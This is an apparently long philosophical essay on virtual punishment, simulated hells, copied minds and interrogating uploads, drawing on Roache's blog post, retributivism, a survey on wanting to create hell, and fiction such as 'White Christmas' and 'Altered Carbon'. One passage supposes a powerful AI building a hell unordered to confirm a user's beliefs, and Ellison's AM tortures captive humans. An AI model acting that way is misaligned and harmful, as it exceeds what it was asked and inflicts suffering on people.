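In *Enhanced punishment*, an August 2013 post on an Oxford ethics blog, the philosopher Rebecca Roache considered how a real state might use such technology. She began with Daniel Pelka, a four-year-old British boy whose mother and stepfather had starved and beaten him to death. A judge had just sentenced each of them to life with a minimum of thirty years, which Roache called "almost laughably inadequate" compared with what they had done. She assumed, without arguing for it, that they deserved retributive punishment. She also thought that they had received the heaviest sentence British law allowed. Readers pointed out that thirty years was only the earliest they could be paroled, and that British judges can imprison murderers for their whole lives.

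Roache described four technologies that might make the worst criminals' sentences more severe:

- Treatments against ageing could keep a prisoner alive for several hundred years.
- Research on what makes time seem to pass slowly, such as fear, drugs or a low body temperature, could guide the design of prisons.
- Robot guards could replace human ones, who have reason to keep prisoners fairly content for the sake of their own safety.
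- The state could upload a criminal and run the upload a million times faster than normal, so that he served a thousand years in eight and a half hours.

Her figure for the last one, which she took from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is slightly low. A thousand years contain about 8.77 million hours, so at a millionfold speed-up they would take about 8 hours and 46 minutes. The police officer's setting in "White Christmas" is 526 times faster. Roache added that a few more hours could provide several hundred years of treatment and rehabilitation. Three hours would provide about 342 years, and someone who had just served a thousand years of hard labour would probably need them.

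Making time seem slow is much less drastic than running an upload quickly, because a prisoner who finds an hour endless still lives through only an hour. Roache later told Aeon magazine that someone might develop a drug to make a prisoner feel he was serving a thousand years. Neatorama's *Technology Could Make Star Trek Real by Making Prison Life Hell* quotes the same interview, in which she mentioned a prison in the Spanish Civil War that used modern art to make the surroundings unpleasant.

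In March 2014, after newspapers had picked up the story, Roache added a note to the post saying that she did not advocate these punishments. *The future of punishment* explains that she was working with Anders Sandberg and Hannah Maslen on a paper about how technology might change punishment and what ethical problems could follow. In an earlier reply to a reader, she had assumed that a state could make its harshest sentences more unpleasant without reaching torture, and said she wanted people to debate whether technology could help. She did not want anyone to use a method that turned out to be inhumane. She also had "serious doubts" that philosophers would ever understand uploading well enough to make it a practicable punishment.

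### Roache's critics

Ari Schulman, writing for The New Atlantis, disputed that this was neutral exploration. He complained that Roache had argued at length for the punishments without raising a single ethical objection, and was now calling the result a mere discussion. He overstated his case, because Roache does say in the post that what counts as humane treatment is debatable, and she raises the problem of personal identity. But she gave those doubts far less space than the benefits, and a reader could easily have taken the post for a proposal.

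Owen Schaefer commented that most prisoners prefer a life sentence to death, so extra centuries of life might be a gift. To make sure an upload's extra years were a punishment, the state would have to make them miserable, which would be psychological torture. Roache later asked, in a passage that Afflictor reprints, whether a sentence of several hundred years would be more or less severe than a life sentence today.

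David Wallace argued more simply in another comment that whips, racks and branding irons already exist, and Britain does not use them because it thinks a state should not inflict that much suffering on anybody. If Britain changed its mind, it could inflict such suffering without uploading. Roache answered that she was interested in punishments between present prisons and torture. That may cover an uglier cell or a duller routine, but a thousand years of hard labour seems far too severe to count as less than torture. In a critique on Practical Ethics, the blog that had published Roache's post, Luke Davies argued that simulated labour would do severe psychological damage even though it could not harm the body.

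The law blog barnoldlaw's *Robot Ethics* (2013) objected that Roache treated imprisonment as retribution and ignored containment. Sandberg thought the press had misrepresented Roache, but he held a similar view. He wrote in reply to Davies that rehabilitation and keeping dangerous people away from the public seemed to him much more plausible reasons for punishment, and that neither benefits from added suffering.

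Fight Aging!'s *And Now For Something Reprehensible* (2013) warned that states soon apply methods devised for the worst offenders to anyone without the power to escape them. The low cost of virtual sentences would make this more likely. Forty years in an ordinary prison costs taxpayers about ten times as much as four, which gives judges one reason for restraint. In a simulation running a million times faster than real time, the longer sentence would take only 19 minutes more.

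### Whether a copy inherits guilt

Roache saw that the criminal serves the sentence only if uploading moves him into the computer rather than copying him. If the scan destroys his brain and the upload is a new person, the state has executed the criminal and imprisoned someone else.

Suppose a clinic copies a woman on Monday, she robs a bank on Tuesday, and the police copy her on Wednesday. The Monday copy is innocent because, even if she was planning the robbery, she didn't carry it out. The Wednesday copy remembers pointing the gun, has the same character as the robber and may not be sorry.

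Memory alone can't make the Wednesday copy guilty. O'Brien remembers murdering a friend who never existed, and no court should try him for it. Memory isn't necessary for guilt either, since a robber who forgot the robbery after a head injury would still have committed it. The copy's memories have a better source than O'Brien's, because a real robbery caused them.

The case for holding an uploaded copy guilty of the original's crime is easiest to see when the original no longer exists. Suppose a robber has herself uploaded, which destroys her brain, and the upload goes on spending the stolen money. Few people would excuse the upload just because she never had a body. But if she is guilty, it is hard to see how she would be innocent had the original survived, since her mind and history would be the same in both cases.

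Accepting this means, uncomfortably, that the police can create guilty people whenever they like. They made the Wednesday copy in order to punish her, and she has never done anything except be in the cell where she woke up. Someone who thinks only the person who acted can be guilty will call her innocent, but then has to explain why the robber who destroyed her own brain hasn't found a perfect way to escape justice.

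Whichever view is right about the copy, the original has not been punished. If the court sends her home while the copy serves a thousand years, she has neither lost nor learned anything, and she can rob another bank. The court could try to give her the copy's memories afterwards, but that would leave her in much the same state as O'Brien.

Running more copies would not lengthen the sentence either. If a thousand copies each serve one year, the total is a thousand years of imprisonment, but nobody has served more than one. The total still matters, because there are now a thousand prisoners. When Mieli frees le Flambeur, she tells him that several million of him are still in the Dilemma Prison. The Archons are either holding millions of innocent people, if copies don't inherit guilt, or punishing one thief's crimes millions of times, if they do.

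### Deterrence when the prisoner is home for dinner

An ordinary prison sentence is unpleasant to serve, and it also damages the prisoner's life outside. He may lose his job and his marriage, and his children grow up without him. A sentence served in a short time avoids these losses. O'Brien comes home to the same post and a wife who is still pregnant. Avoiding these losses reduces S, the severity of the punishment, in the deterrence condition p × S > G.

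Speed may not reduce the threat by much. O'Brien has to relearn his tools, and has been away for so long in his own mind that he has forgotten his wife is pregnant. Speed could even make the threat worse for people who care little about the distant future. If a man gives each year of prison 10/11 of the weight of the year before, because it is further off, twenty ordinary years trouble him only as much as 9.4 immediate ones. If a machine delivers all twenty by this evening, he gives every year its full weight.

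If the court punishes only a copy, whether the threat deters a would-be bank robber depends on how he thinks about copies. He might expect to wake up as either the original or the copy, and be frightened. If he regards the copy as a different person, the threat may not deter him, because someone willing to rob a bank may not care much about a stranger's suffering.

Other people also need to believe in the punishment, but a man who serves a fast sentence leaves for court in the morning and comes back that night looking no older. To frighten his neighbours, the government would have to show them what happened to him that day, much as the Pavulean authorities show visitors their Hell.

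## Retribution and revenge: suffering as what someone deserves

At the end of "White Christmas", police officers leave a digital copy of a murder suspect running because they think he deserves to suffer. He has already confessed, so they have no practical use for him, and they don't try to deter anyone else with his punishment.

Retributivism is the view that wrongdoers deserve to suffer, even if their suffering does no further good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Retributive Justice* (2014) adds that the punisher must have the standing to punish, and that the punishment must not exceed what is proportionate to the wrong.

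The encyclopedia also describes a case that tests whether someone is a retributivist. A judge has to sentence a rapist whom illness has since left unable to attack anyone. She could send him to a tropical island of his choice, provided that he regularly puts on prison clothes and poses for a camera. If the trick stayed secret, it would deter other rapists as well as a real sentence would, but many people still feel that the judge would be letting him off. A court with uploads could likewise send its convicts to somewhere like San Junipero and broadcast faked footage of hell. Making the convicts suffer would then add nothing to deterrence, so anyone who objects to more than the lying wants the suffering itself, which is a retributivist reason for a government to run a real hell.

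Many people seem to punish in this spirit, whatever reasons they give. In 2002 the psychologists Kevin Carlsmith and John Darley and the legal scholar Paul Robinson reported experiments in which people set sentences for imaginary criminals. The participants paid close attention to how serious the crime was and much less to whether the sentence would deter others, even though they said they approved of deterrence. The Pavulean Representative could therefore have been sincere in his speech and still wanted the Hell for another reason.

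### Nozick's distinctions

Retributivists usually insist that they are not talking about revenge. The philosopher Robert Nozick drew five distinctions in 1981, which Ken Levy (2014), in *Why Retributivism Needs Consequentialism*, quotes at length:

- Retribution is for a wrong, while revenge may be for any injury or slight.
- Retribution has an internal limit, set by how serious the wrong was. Revenge needs no limit.
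- Revenge is personal. An agent of retribution may have no tie to the victim.
- Avengers take pleasure in the other person's suffering. Agents of retribution may feel nothing, or may feel pleasure that someone is doing justice.
- Agents of retribution commit themselves to punishing similar wrongs in similar ways, while avengers need not even avenge every wrong done to themselves.

Rosebury (2009), in *Private Revenge and its Relation to Punishment*, rejects the distinction based on pleasure. He imagines a mother who kills her child's murderer only because she cannot bear his continued existence. She does not enjoy his pain, but her act is surely revenge. Rosebury prefers to define revenge as deliberate injury motivated by resentment of an injury to the avenger or someone else.

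Levy's more basic objection is that all five distinctions could hold even if vengeance is the emotion that makes people want criminals to get what they deserve. A judge who has no tie to the victim and follows general rules and strict limits may still be acting for a public that wants to get even. Nozick might not have minded this much. *Nozick's Revenge* (2009) notes that he stressed the analogy between retribution and revenge, which most retributivists try to play down.

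The distinctions therefore concern how people punish more than what they feel. The internal limit is the most useful of them for judging a virtual hell, because an outsider can check it without knowing what the punisher feels. The outsider only has to ask whether somebody has decided when the suffering will stop, and why it will stop then.

### The end of "White Christmas"

The suspect, Joe, killed his former girlfriend's father and left her small daughter to die in the cold. The real Joe refuses to talk, so Matt gets the confession from a copy who doesn't know he is one. According to Reactor, the real Joe then faces a life sentence. The officers, about to leave for the Christmas break, set the copy's cookie to run at 1,000 years a minute as a "fitting punishment". The copy is in a cottage where Wizzard's "I Wish It Could Be Christmas Everyday" plays on a loop. According to TV Tropes, he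 can also see the girl's frozen body from the window.

One day at this setting lasts 1.44 million years for the copy, nearly five times as long as our species has existed. At five minutes a play, the copy would hear the song about 150 billion times. If the real Joe's life sentence means forty years, the copy serves the same time in 2.4 seconds.

Reactor expects that the ordeal will have turned the copy's brain "to mush" by the time the officers return. If so, he may suffer for far less than 1.44 million years, because a ruined mind may not feel much. But the officers don't know how long his mind will last and don't try to find out.

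Joe committed a terrible wrong, so the punishment looks like retribution on Nozick's first distinction. But it has no internal limit, because the officers choose only how fast time passes, and the total length depends on when somebody comes back to work. An extra day's holiday would add another 1.44 million years, although Joe's guilt would be the same.

The personal tie is harder to judge. The officers have no known connection with the dead, and Stainton (2006) argues in *Revenge* that someone who harms a person on another's behalf isn't himself taking revenge. His example is a man whom the original victim pays to do it. Rosebury would count the officers as avengers if they resent what happened to the girl. Levy thinks a state that punishes a criminal acts as the victim's avenging agent, but no court has ordered this punishment, and the girl's mother hasn't asked for it.

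The officers show little sign of pleasure or principle, and Reactor calls their cruelty casual. They use the language of retribution, but their punishment has no limit and follows no rule, since nothing suggests that they would do the same to every murderer's copy.

Sci-fi Interfaces argues that the officers know they are torturing the copy and, like Greta, excuse it as "just code". But if the copy is just code, it can't deserve anything. To see the setting as a punishment, the officers have to regard the copy as enough of a person to be guilty of Joe's crimes, which is doubtful anyway, but not enough of one for 1.44 million years of suffering to matter.

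Real people can be just as casual about suffering they think is deserved. *Retribution*, a law professor's essay on criminal justice reform, describes an execution in Arizona that lasted over two hours and seemed to cause the condemned man considerable pain. Some citizens said he deserved it, and one said he deserved to take longer to die.

The officers also give Joe's copy no way of knowing that the song is a sentence, because nobody tells him he has received one. Mario Gollwitzer and Markus Denzler reported in 2009 that people who wanted revenge were satisfied when the offender showed that he understood why he was suffering, but that seeing him suffer was not enough.

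### AM's revenge

In Harlan Ellison's story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967), a military supercomputer called AM becomes conscious, kills nearly everyone on Earth and keeps five people to torment. They still have bodies, so their hell is not strictly virtual, although AM can fill it with illusions. The story opens in their 109th year there, according to LitCharts.

Ted, one of the five, explains AM's motive in a passage reprinted in LitCharts' *God, Humans, and Free Will*. He says humans gave AM a mind "inadvertently", and it could do nothing with its creativity. Creating a mind that will be miserable is a serious harm. But retributivists think people deserve punishment only for wrongs they are to blame for, and humans may not be to blame for an accident. Revenge doesn't require that kind of blame, only a grievance like AM's.

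AM's hatred has no limit either, so no amount of torture could be in proportion to it. In a speech reproduced in Scientific American's *Neuroscience in Fiction*, AM says that it contains 387.44 million miles of printed circuits, and that engraving the word "hate" on every tiny fraction of that length would not express a billionth of what it feels.

AM may have the wrong victims, since Ellison gives no sign that the five had any part in building it. Stainton argues that someone who attacks a person he knows to be blameless is only venting his anger. The exception is an avenger who believes that every member of a group shares responsibility for what the group did. AM hates humans in general, so it can sincerely seek revenge on these five. But Stainton thinks that an avenger *gets* revenge only if the victims really are responsible. If the five aren't, AM has tortured them for over a century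 without avenging itself. Rosebury would call this "misdirected revenge", a term he suggests for Britain's bombing of German cities, to the extent that people meant it as revenge for the Luftwaffe's raids.

The torture hasn't made AM feel any better. In a 2008 study, Carlsmith, Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert had people play a game in which one player cheated the rest. Those who could punish the cheat expected to feel better afterward, but they felt worse than people who had no chance to punish. The researchers thought punishing had kept the cheat on the punishers' minds. An avenger who still feels angry may conclude that he hasn't punished enough and continue.

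Thomas Hobbes argued in the seventeenth century that revenge aims to make an enemy acknowledge that his own action has hurt him. Rosebury explains that, for Hobbes, revenge therefore cannot aim at the enemy's death, since the dead acknowledge nothing. AM goes to great lengths to keep its victims alive because it can prevent death but cannot create life, a point that Encyclopedia.com's *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream* takes from the critic George Edward Slusser. Four of the five victims escape by dying before AM can stop them. AM then gives Ted, the survivor, a body that can't harm itself. If the victims had been uploads, AM could have restarted the other four from saved copies.

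### Thomas Riemann's self-punishment

In Greg Egan's *Permutation City* (1994), Thomas Riemann, a rich banker who lives on as an upload, punishes himself. As a young man he killed a woman called Anna, and nobody held him accountable. Much later, he relives the killing again and again in a simulation he created.

Riemann isn't taking revenge, because he did the harm rather than suffering it and he does not enjoy his punishment. On most of Nozick's tests, he is a better example of retribution than the police in "White Christmas". The exception is the internal limit on punishment, since a man who judges and punishes himself may never feel that he has suffered enough. Riemann also can't count on a power cut to end his sentence, because he has bought a place in a simulated universe whose seller promises that nobody can ever shut it down.

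The philosopher Michael Moore uses a case like this to defend retributivism. He hopes that if he had committed a horrible crime, he would "feel guilty unto death" and welcome punishment, and he thinks it would be condescending to judge other criminals by a lower standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports several replies, including that Moore may be describing only how an innocent person imagines guilt. Egan's Riemann has real guilt and reaches Moore's conclusion, but Egan could have written him to reach a different one.

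The other replies fit Riemann's case better. His guilt might have been enough without the punishment, or it might have become a kind of sickness, as Nietzsche thought guilt was. And people may do things to themselves that nobody else may do to them, such as imposing a forty-day fast.

### The argument for a made hell

A society that wants to build a hell because people deserve one needs three premises:

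1. Wrongdoers deserve to suffer.
2. Some of them deserve to suffer without end.
3. People may inflict the suffering that others deserve.

Many philosophers reject premise 1. T. M. Scanlon finds it "morally repugnant" to think that anyone's suffering could be good in itself. H. L. A. Hart wondered how two evils, wickedness and suffering, could combine to make something good. Others argue that nobody has the kind of free will needed to deserve suffering. The best reply is the example of the rapist on the island, because many people who dislike the premise in the abstract still object to sending him there.

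A critic can answer that this reluctance is only vindictiveness. Levy agrees that the concern with desert comes from a wish for vengeance. He points out that people are outraged when a guilty man goes free, but only mildly disappointed when a very good person goes unrewarded. States have criminal courts, but no equally thorough system for finding and rewarding the virtuous. Levy still defends vengeance when it responds to a real injustice.

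If he is right about the asymmetry, we can test a society's motives by asking whether it builds heavens as eagerly as hells. Many civilisations in *Surface Detail* have both, but the police in "White Christmas" don't copy people to reward them.

Some retributivists avoid the objection to premise 1 by saying that wrongdoers deserve something other than suffering, such as a loss of liberty or the feeling of guilt. This view is easier to accept, but it doesn't support a hell, because an ordinary prison can take away liberty without tormenting anyone.

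Premise 2 conflicts with the retributivists' own rule of proportion. In Levy's example, a thief who gets twenty-five years for taking a $10 item can fairly complain, even though she deserves some punishment. A person can do only a finite amount of harm in a finite life. Suppose a tyrant causes 50 million deaths and each victim loses forty years of life, for a total of two billion years. At the police officer's setting, the tyrant's copy would suffer for two billion years in less than four years of real time. Even if he deserved a thousand times more than that, his sentence would still be finite, not endless.

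A human court can't easily borrow the theologians' argument that sins against an infinitely holy God deserve infinite punishment, because the crimes it judges are against people. If the court claimed that every person has infinite worth, it would have trouble explaining why a punch deserves less punishment than murder, since both would be offences against someone of infinite worth.

A better defence is that the inmates of a hell go on doing wrong while they are there. Suppose a man starts with a fair sentence of *s* years, and each year in hell leads him to commit new wrongs that deserve another *r* years. His total sentence is

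s + rs + r²s + … = s / (1 − r)

as long as *r* is less than 1. A hundred-year sentence becomes 200 years if *r* is 0.5, and 1,000 years if *r* is 0.9. If *r* is 1 or more, he never gets out, although he has never served a year that he didn't deserve.

This shows that an endless punishment could be made up of proportionate parts. But it justifies holding only those who keep doing wrong, so the operators would have to release anyone who had reformed and served the punishment he deserved. The operators also control the conditions that determine *r*. The Argrathi starved Miles O'Brien until he killed his cellmate, and a hell run the same way could keep its inmates forever by driving them to new crimes. It is hard to do any wrong in solitary confinement, where Joe's copy, for example, can do little worse than smash a radio.

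Even religious hells need not be endless. In Buddhism and Hinduism, the dead leave hell when they have exhausted their bad karma.

David Dolinko objects to premise 3, arguing that someone can deserve a thing without anybody having the right to provide it. He describes a father who leaves almost everything to a worthless son and very little to a loving one. The loving son deserves more, but that doesn't entitle a neighbour to take money from the worthless son and give it to him.

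One reply is that a state has a special relationship with its own citizens, so it may punish them when strangers may not. Another, which goes back to Hobbes and John Locke, is that people hand their own right to punish over to the state. But Locke thought this right covered only proportionate punishment, "so far as calm reason and conscience dictates". Victims can't give the state a right they never had, so if no victim may torture a murderer forever, neither may a government that acts for all of them. This second reply therefore supports courts and prisons much better than it supports an endless hell.

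The premises also imply only that people *may* build a hell. Moore, however, thinks retributivism obliges a society to set up institutions of punishment, though he would weigh that duty against the drawbacks. Douglas Husak has observed that few retributivists seem eager to punish people more than states already do.

### How many people say they want a hell

For *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, David Althaus and his co-authors asked 3,082 adults about this in the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. They analysed the answers of only the 1,084 people (about 35 percent) who passed two attention checks, said they had answered honestly and met some other data-quality tests.

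Participants rated three statements on a seven-point scale. One was that if hell did not exist or came to an end, "we should create it to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever". Another was that they would, if they could, create a system that "makes deserving people feel unbearable pain forever", and the third was that the world should have such a system.

Because people often agree with survey statements without thinking, the researchers used a stricter measure that counted only participants who agreed with a statement and also gave consistent answers to two separate questions. Participants had to choose "Forever" from eleven options for how long the most evil people should feel unbearable pain, and they had to answer that at least 1 percent of humanity deserves unbearable pain forever.

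| Statement | US, UK and Pakistan | China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey |
|---|---|---|
| We should create hell | 11–14% | 19–25% |
| I would create such a system | 7–11% | 16–23% |
| The world should have such a system | 8–11% | 19–24% |

More people agreed with the hell statement alone, with 18–20 percent doing so in the British and American samples and 51–57 percent in the other four countries. In Pakistan, 51 percent agreed with it, but only 25 percent also chose "Forever", and fewer than 11 percent met all three conditions. More than half of all participants who passed the filters thought that at least 1 percent of humanity deserves unbearable pain forever, and a quarter said 7 percent or more.

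Random clicking can't easily explain these results. Three of the seven ratings counted as agreement, one of the eleven durations was "Forever", and almost any position on the percentage slider was at least 1 percent, so someone who answered at random would meet all three conditions about 4 percent of the time. The researchers also asked what proportion of people deserve extremely happy lives and excluded anyone whose two percentages added up to more than 110, which would have removed most people who always chose the highest answer.

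The wish to create hell correlated with a measure of sadism (0.25) and with answers to several questions about fanaticism (0.26 to 0.37). The highest correlation was with the view that society should always follow the participant's core principles, whether or not other people agree. These correlations are modest. Sadism, for example, accounts for only about 6 percent of the variation in the wish to create hell.

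Althaus and colleagues list many reasons for caution. The participants were not representative of their countries, translation may have changed what the statements meant, and some people rush through online surveys for the money. Only 13 percent of the Pakistani sample passed the filters. Answers to abstract questions may be a poor guide to what anyone would do. The researchers suspect that many people used the hell statement to express disapproval of evil people.

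In a later discussion, a reader noticed a table that seemed to show that a quarter of Chinese respondents thought at least 58 percent of humanity deserved eternal pain. One of the researchers told readers to ignore the table because its 2,980 participants included many who had not been paying attention. Among the Chinese respondents who passed the filters, a quarter gave figures of 10 percent or more. The reader replied that if careless answers had made so much difference, some probably remained in the filtered data.

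That is a fair worry, especially for comparisons between countries. The survey still suggests that the idea of building a hell appeals to far more people than a reader might expect from the plot of *Surface Detail*, though it doesn't show that one person in eight would build one.

### From attitudes to a built hell

Most people who want revenge on evildoers have only a few evildoers in mind. Althaus and colleagues worry about fanatics because they may think that everyone who disagrees with them deserves to suffer, and that their enemies can never change. The researchers describe several ways fanatics might come to build a hell.

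Religious fanatics might try to make their scriptures come true, as many species in *Surface Detail* did. People already act to fulfil prophecies. The jihadist group ISIS valued the Syrian town of Dabiq far beyond its military importance because a saying attributed to Muhammad placed an apocalyptic battle there.

A very powerful AI might also build a hell without being ordered to, if its main goal were to confirm its user's beliefs. Thomas Aquinas wrote that the blessed in heaven can see the sufferings of the damned. A believer who woke up in an artificial paradise might therefore expect to see the damned suffer, and the AI might build a hell to meet that expectation. New religions, or new readings of old ones, could add other reasons that nobody can predict.

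Orthodox theology opposes all this. Christianity and Islam reserve the judgement of the dead to God, and Althaus and colleagues know of no serious theologian who has called for a technological hell. Most believers would think such a hell blasphemous. Traditional believers often accept that some people deserve to suffer without end, but deny that humans may inflict that suffering. Many modern Christians also reject the idea of endless suffering, believing that God will eventually save everyone or that the damned will cease to exist.

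Secular fanatics can't leave punishment to God. The Soviet, Maoist and Khmer Rouge regimes all tortured people systematically, and Althaus and colleagues think they were often crueler than they needed to be to frighten people or extract information. A future regime with powerful AI might build a hell for traitors or counter-revolutionaries.

People who are not fanatics can have similar wishes. The neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky opens his book *Behave* with a detailed fantasy about torturing Hitler, though he insists he would never want to act on it. At present, acting on such a fantasy would take great effort and many willing helpers. The researchers warn that with a sufficiently powerful AI, it might take only answering a question about what one wants.

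## Interrogation: copies made to extract information

An interrogator, unlike someone who wants revenge, should welcome a painless alternative to making his prisoner suffer, because he wants a name, a code or a confession. He has no reason to hurt a prisoner who would tell him everything willingly, or to keep hurting one who has already given him the answer.

### What a simulation offers an interrogator

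A living prisoner can die before he talks. In November 2002 Gul Rahman died in CIA custody in Afghanistan after his captors left him chained to a concrete floor in the cold, wearing only a sweatshirt. An upload can't freeze to death, and an interrogator who ruins a copy still has the original, who may never learn of the questioning.

A prisoner can also hold out until his accomplices have moved and his information is worthless. In the world of Richard Morgan's novel *Altered Carbon* (2002), eight or nine months can pass in virtual reality during one day outside, according to TV Tropes. At that rate, a prisoner who resists for a virtual week delays his captors by about 40 minutes.

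An interrogator who can reset the subject remembers every earlier attempt, while the subject remembers none of them. He can also run several copies in parallel, threaten one, befriend another and compare their answers. Because he controls everything the subjects see and hear, he can persuade them that they are at home, or that the police lost interest in them years ago.

A copy knows only what the original knew at the time of the scan. In *Altered Carbon*, a rich man named Laurens Bancroft backs up his mind every 48 hours. After his death, he is restored with no memory of his last two days and hires a detective to find out who killed him.

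### Pain in *Altered Carbon*

Everyone in the novel has a "stack", a device at the base of the skull that stores memories and personality. When the body dies, people who can afford it have the stack moved to another body, or "sleeve". Nussbaum (2018) observes in *A Political History of the Future* that the body has become another possession that people can insure or trade up.

The detective is Takeshi Kovacs, a former soldier. According to SuperSummary's *Altered Carbon*, his enemies ambush him at a brothel, upload him into virtual reality at a clinic and torture him. They call him Ryker, but Kovacs doesn't know who that is. Ryker is a policeman who once investigated a girl's death, and Kovacs is wearing his body.

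The torturers give him the simulated body of a young woman, burn her feet and tear out her nails. Laeta Kalogridis, who ran the television version, told Gizmodo Australia that in the book a woman makes a better victim because "she feels more and she endures longer". Kalogridis cut the female body because she feared the scene would be exploitative on screen. The scene shows how freely a torturer can alter a victim in a simulation, but a body that endures longer is a strange choice for an interrogator, who should want the victim to give in quickly.

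Kovacs truthfully tells his captors that he isn't Ryker, but they keep torturing him until they believe him. A prisoner has little reason to tell the truth when his captors can't distinguish it from a lie.

The clinic's staff do seem to want information and not pain for its own sake. They stop once they accept that they have the wrong man, and a mercenary called Trepp offers to take him to someone who can clear things up. He kills her, goes back to the clinic and kills everyone there. The staff would have been safer torturing a copy and deleting it, because the man himself left the simulation remembering all of it.

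The novel's technology is also badly suited to long interrogations, because the victim eventually becomes unable to answer questions. According to TV Tropes, the virtual body resets when it is close to death but the victim's memory does not, so the torment accumulates until it nearly destroys the mind.

Kovacs later helps a police detective, Kristin Ortega, question an assassin in virtual reality. SuperSummary reports that the assassin admits nothing. Kovacs and Ortega get their next lead by bugging his lawyer's office.

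### Deception in "White Christmas"

In "White Christmas," the murder suspect Joe refuses to speak to the police. They get his confession without physical force, by having Matt talk to a copy of him.

Joe's copy wakes in a bare bedroom in a snowed-in outpost and finds Matt roasting potatoes in the kitchen. According to Reactor's *Technology is the Worst Gift in Black Mirror* (2014), Matt tells him that they have been there for five years and that he still doesn't know what brought Joe there. Over Christmas lunch, Matt confesses some of his own misdeeds, including his work on Greta's copy, and Joe slowly begins to talk. As he talks, the outpost turns into the cabin where he committed the murder, and Matt disappears.

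The interrogation depends on Joe's copy not knowing that he is a copy, whereas Matt had told Greta's copy what she was. Matt questions Joe's copy to avoid prison for failing to report a death. The police keep their promise not to jail him, but put him on a register that blocks him from seeing or hearing anyone ever again. They leave Joe's copy running as a punishment.

Canadian police have used a similar method without uploads. In a "Mr Big" operation, undercover officers pose as a criminal gang, befriend a suspect, give him paid work and then have the gang's boss ask about his past. Some suspects invent or exaggerate crimes to impress the boss. Kyle Unger confessed to a murder in one of these operations, but he mentioned a bridge that didn't exist at the time of the killing. A court acquitted him in 2009. In 2014 the Supreme Court of Canada ruled that judges should presume such confessions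 inadmissible unless the prosecution shows that their value as evidence outweighs the harm they might do to the fairness of the trial.

Joe has less to gain from inventing a murder than a man who hopes to join a gang. But he has been lonely, and a companion who has just confessed to something shameful seems to expect a confession in return. Matt may also have given away details of the crime. Reactor's reviewer thinks Joe grasps what happened to the little girl only when Matt makes him face it, though a reader replied that Joe seemed to know already. If Joe worked it out from Matt's questions, his account of her death is poor evidence. The legal scholar Brandon Garrett studied about forty people who had confessed to crimes and whom DNA tests later cleared. Nearly all their confessions included details that, according to the police, only the criminal could have known. Most likely, the police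 had revealed those details by accident.

The police want a confession more than they want information, and the two aims can conflict. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction mentions that old Chinese courts needed a confession before they could formally sentence anyone, which made torture an essential part of the system. A false confession would also satisfy such a rule.

The trick would also stop working once it became widely known. After the first televised trial, any suspect who woke in an unfamiliar place without remembering the journey would guess that they were a copy and keep quiet. Resetting the copy wouldn't remove this suspicion, because the original would have had it before the scan. Suspects in real cells would also start to wonder whether they were copies, and the police might get fewer confessions than before.

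### Repeated attempts in SOMA

SOMA (2015) is a horror game set in a ruined underwater research station. Its hero, Simon, and his guide, Catherine, need a security code from a staff member. The staff are dead or unable to help, but the station still has scans of their brains. Simon and Catherine, who are themselves copies run from brain scans, interrogate a copy of a staff member to get the code.

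Gamepressure's *Theta station*, a guide to this part of the game, has the player choose a man called Brandon Wan and run him in several simulated settings. The first runs fail, and according to TV Tropes, Catherine and Simon have to restart Brandon every time he panics. They then search his old quarters and find a recording of the voice of Alice, a woman he was close to. According to The Escapist, this lets Catherine impersonate her.

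Gamepressure recommends running Brandon with "Alice" on a beach, then in a ski lodge and finally in the room where the station scanned its staff. He gives up the code in the scan room, probably because the last thing he remembers is sitting down to be scanned. Unlike on the beach, he has no reason to wonder how he got there.

Brandon's interrogators need him calm, and each panic ruins a run. Until the end, his suffering is therefore mostly a side effect of their failures. TV Tropes points out that once Catherine has the code, she tells Brandon he is only a simulation and shuts him down. The site calls this needless, though it allows that she may have been under a lot of stress. The player can then delete the staff's scans or just turn off the computer.

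This method can succeed even if each attempt is unlikely to. Suppose each new setting has a one in twenty chance of fooling the subject. The chance that at least one of sixty settings works is

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95

On average, nineteen runs fail before one succeeds, so nineteen frightened men wake up somewhere impossible and are gone a few minutes later. None of them leaves a memory behind, but they were still afraid, just as a patient who wakes in agony during an operation has still suffered even if a drug makes him forget it by the evening.

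### Why question a mind instead of reading it

All three interrogations involve minds stored as data. If Brandon is a file, Catherine should be able to open it and look for the code.

The stories need to assume that people can run a mind without being able to read it. Similarly, the owner of a gramophone can play a recorded speech without being able to read the words from the groove or knowing how it stores them. A technician could copy every connection in a brain, and the rules for how its cells affect one another, without knowing which connections hold a code. To learn the code, he would have to run the copy.

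Real neuroscience gives the assumption some support. In 2012 Susumu Tonegawa's laboratory labelled the brain cells that were active while mice learned to fear a particular place. When the researchers later switched those cells on with light, the mice froze in a place where nothing bad had ever happened. But the researchers knew what the memory was about only because they had created it, and could not have worked it out from the cells.

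Other research suggests the gap could narrow. In 2023 Jerry Tang, Alexander Huth and colleagues used brain scans to reconstruct the gist of stories that volunteers heard or silently imagined. Their decoder needed about sixteen hours of recordings from each volunteer, worked badly on anyone else, and failed when the volunteer deliberately thought about other things. Somebody who owned a copy would have fewer problems, because he could play it stories for years, record every cell perfectly and restart it whenever it resisted.

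An interrogator might not need a full decoder. Japanese police use a procedure called the concealed information test, in which they name several possible details of a crime and watch for a bodily reaction to the true one. There are 10,000 possible four-digit codes, but if Brandon's brain reacts to each correct digit separately, Catherine could test all ten digits for each position in 40 questions, without Brandon saying anything. The test works only when the interrogator can list the possible answers, so it would help much less with an open question such as what an enemy is planning.

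The assumption is therefore believable for a society that has only just learned to run minds, but harder to accept in one that has been storing them for centuries. *Altered Carbon* is inconsistent about it. Criminals called dippers intercept minds in transit and piece together moments from people's lives, as SuperSummary explains. So at least some memories are readable, yet the plot depends on courts having to wake a murder victim to hear her evidence. The villain staffs a brothel where clients kill the women, and she chooses Catholics because their religion forbids anyone to revive them as witnesses. The plan would fail if the police could look up the killer's face in a dead woman's stack.

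*Black Mirror* has the same difficulty. Reactor mentions the "grain", an implant in another episode that records its owner's past, and says that series creator Charlie Brooker has confirmed that the episodes share a universe. In "Crocodile" (2017), an insurance investigator uses a machine to display witnesses' visual memories. The police in "White Christmas" may live before that machine exists, since otherwise they would not have needed the outpost or Matt.

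### Whether torture produces true information

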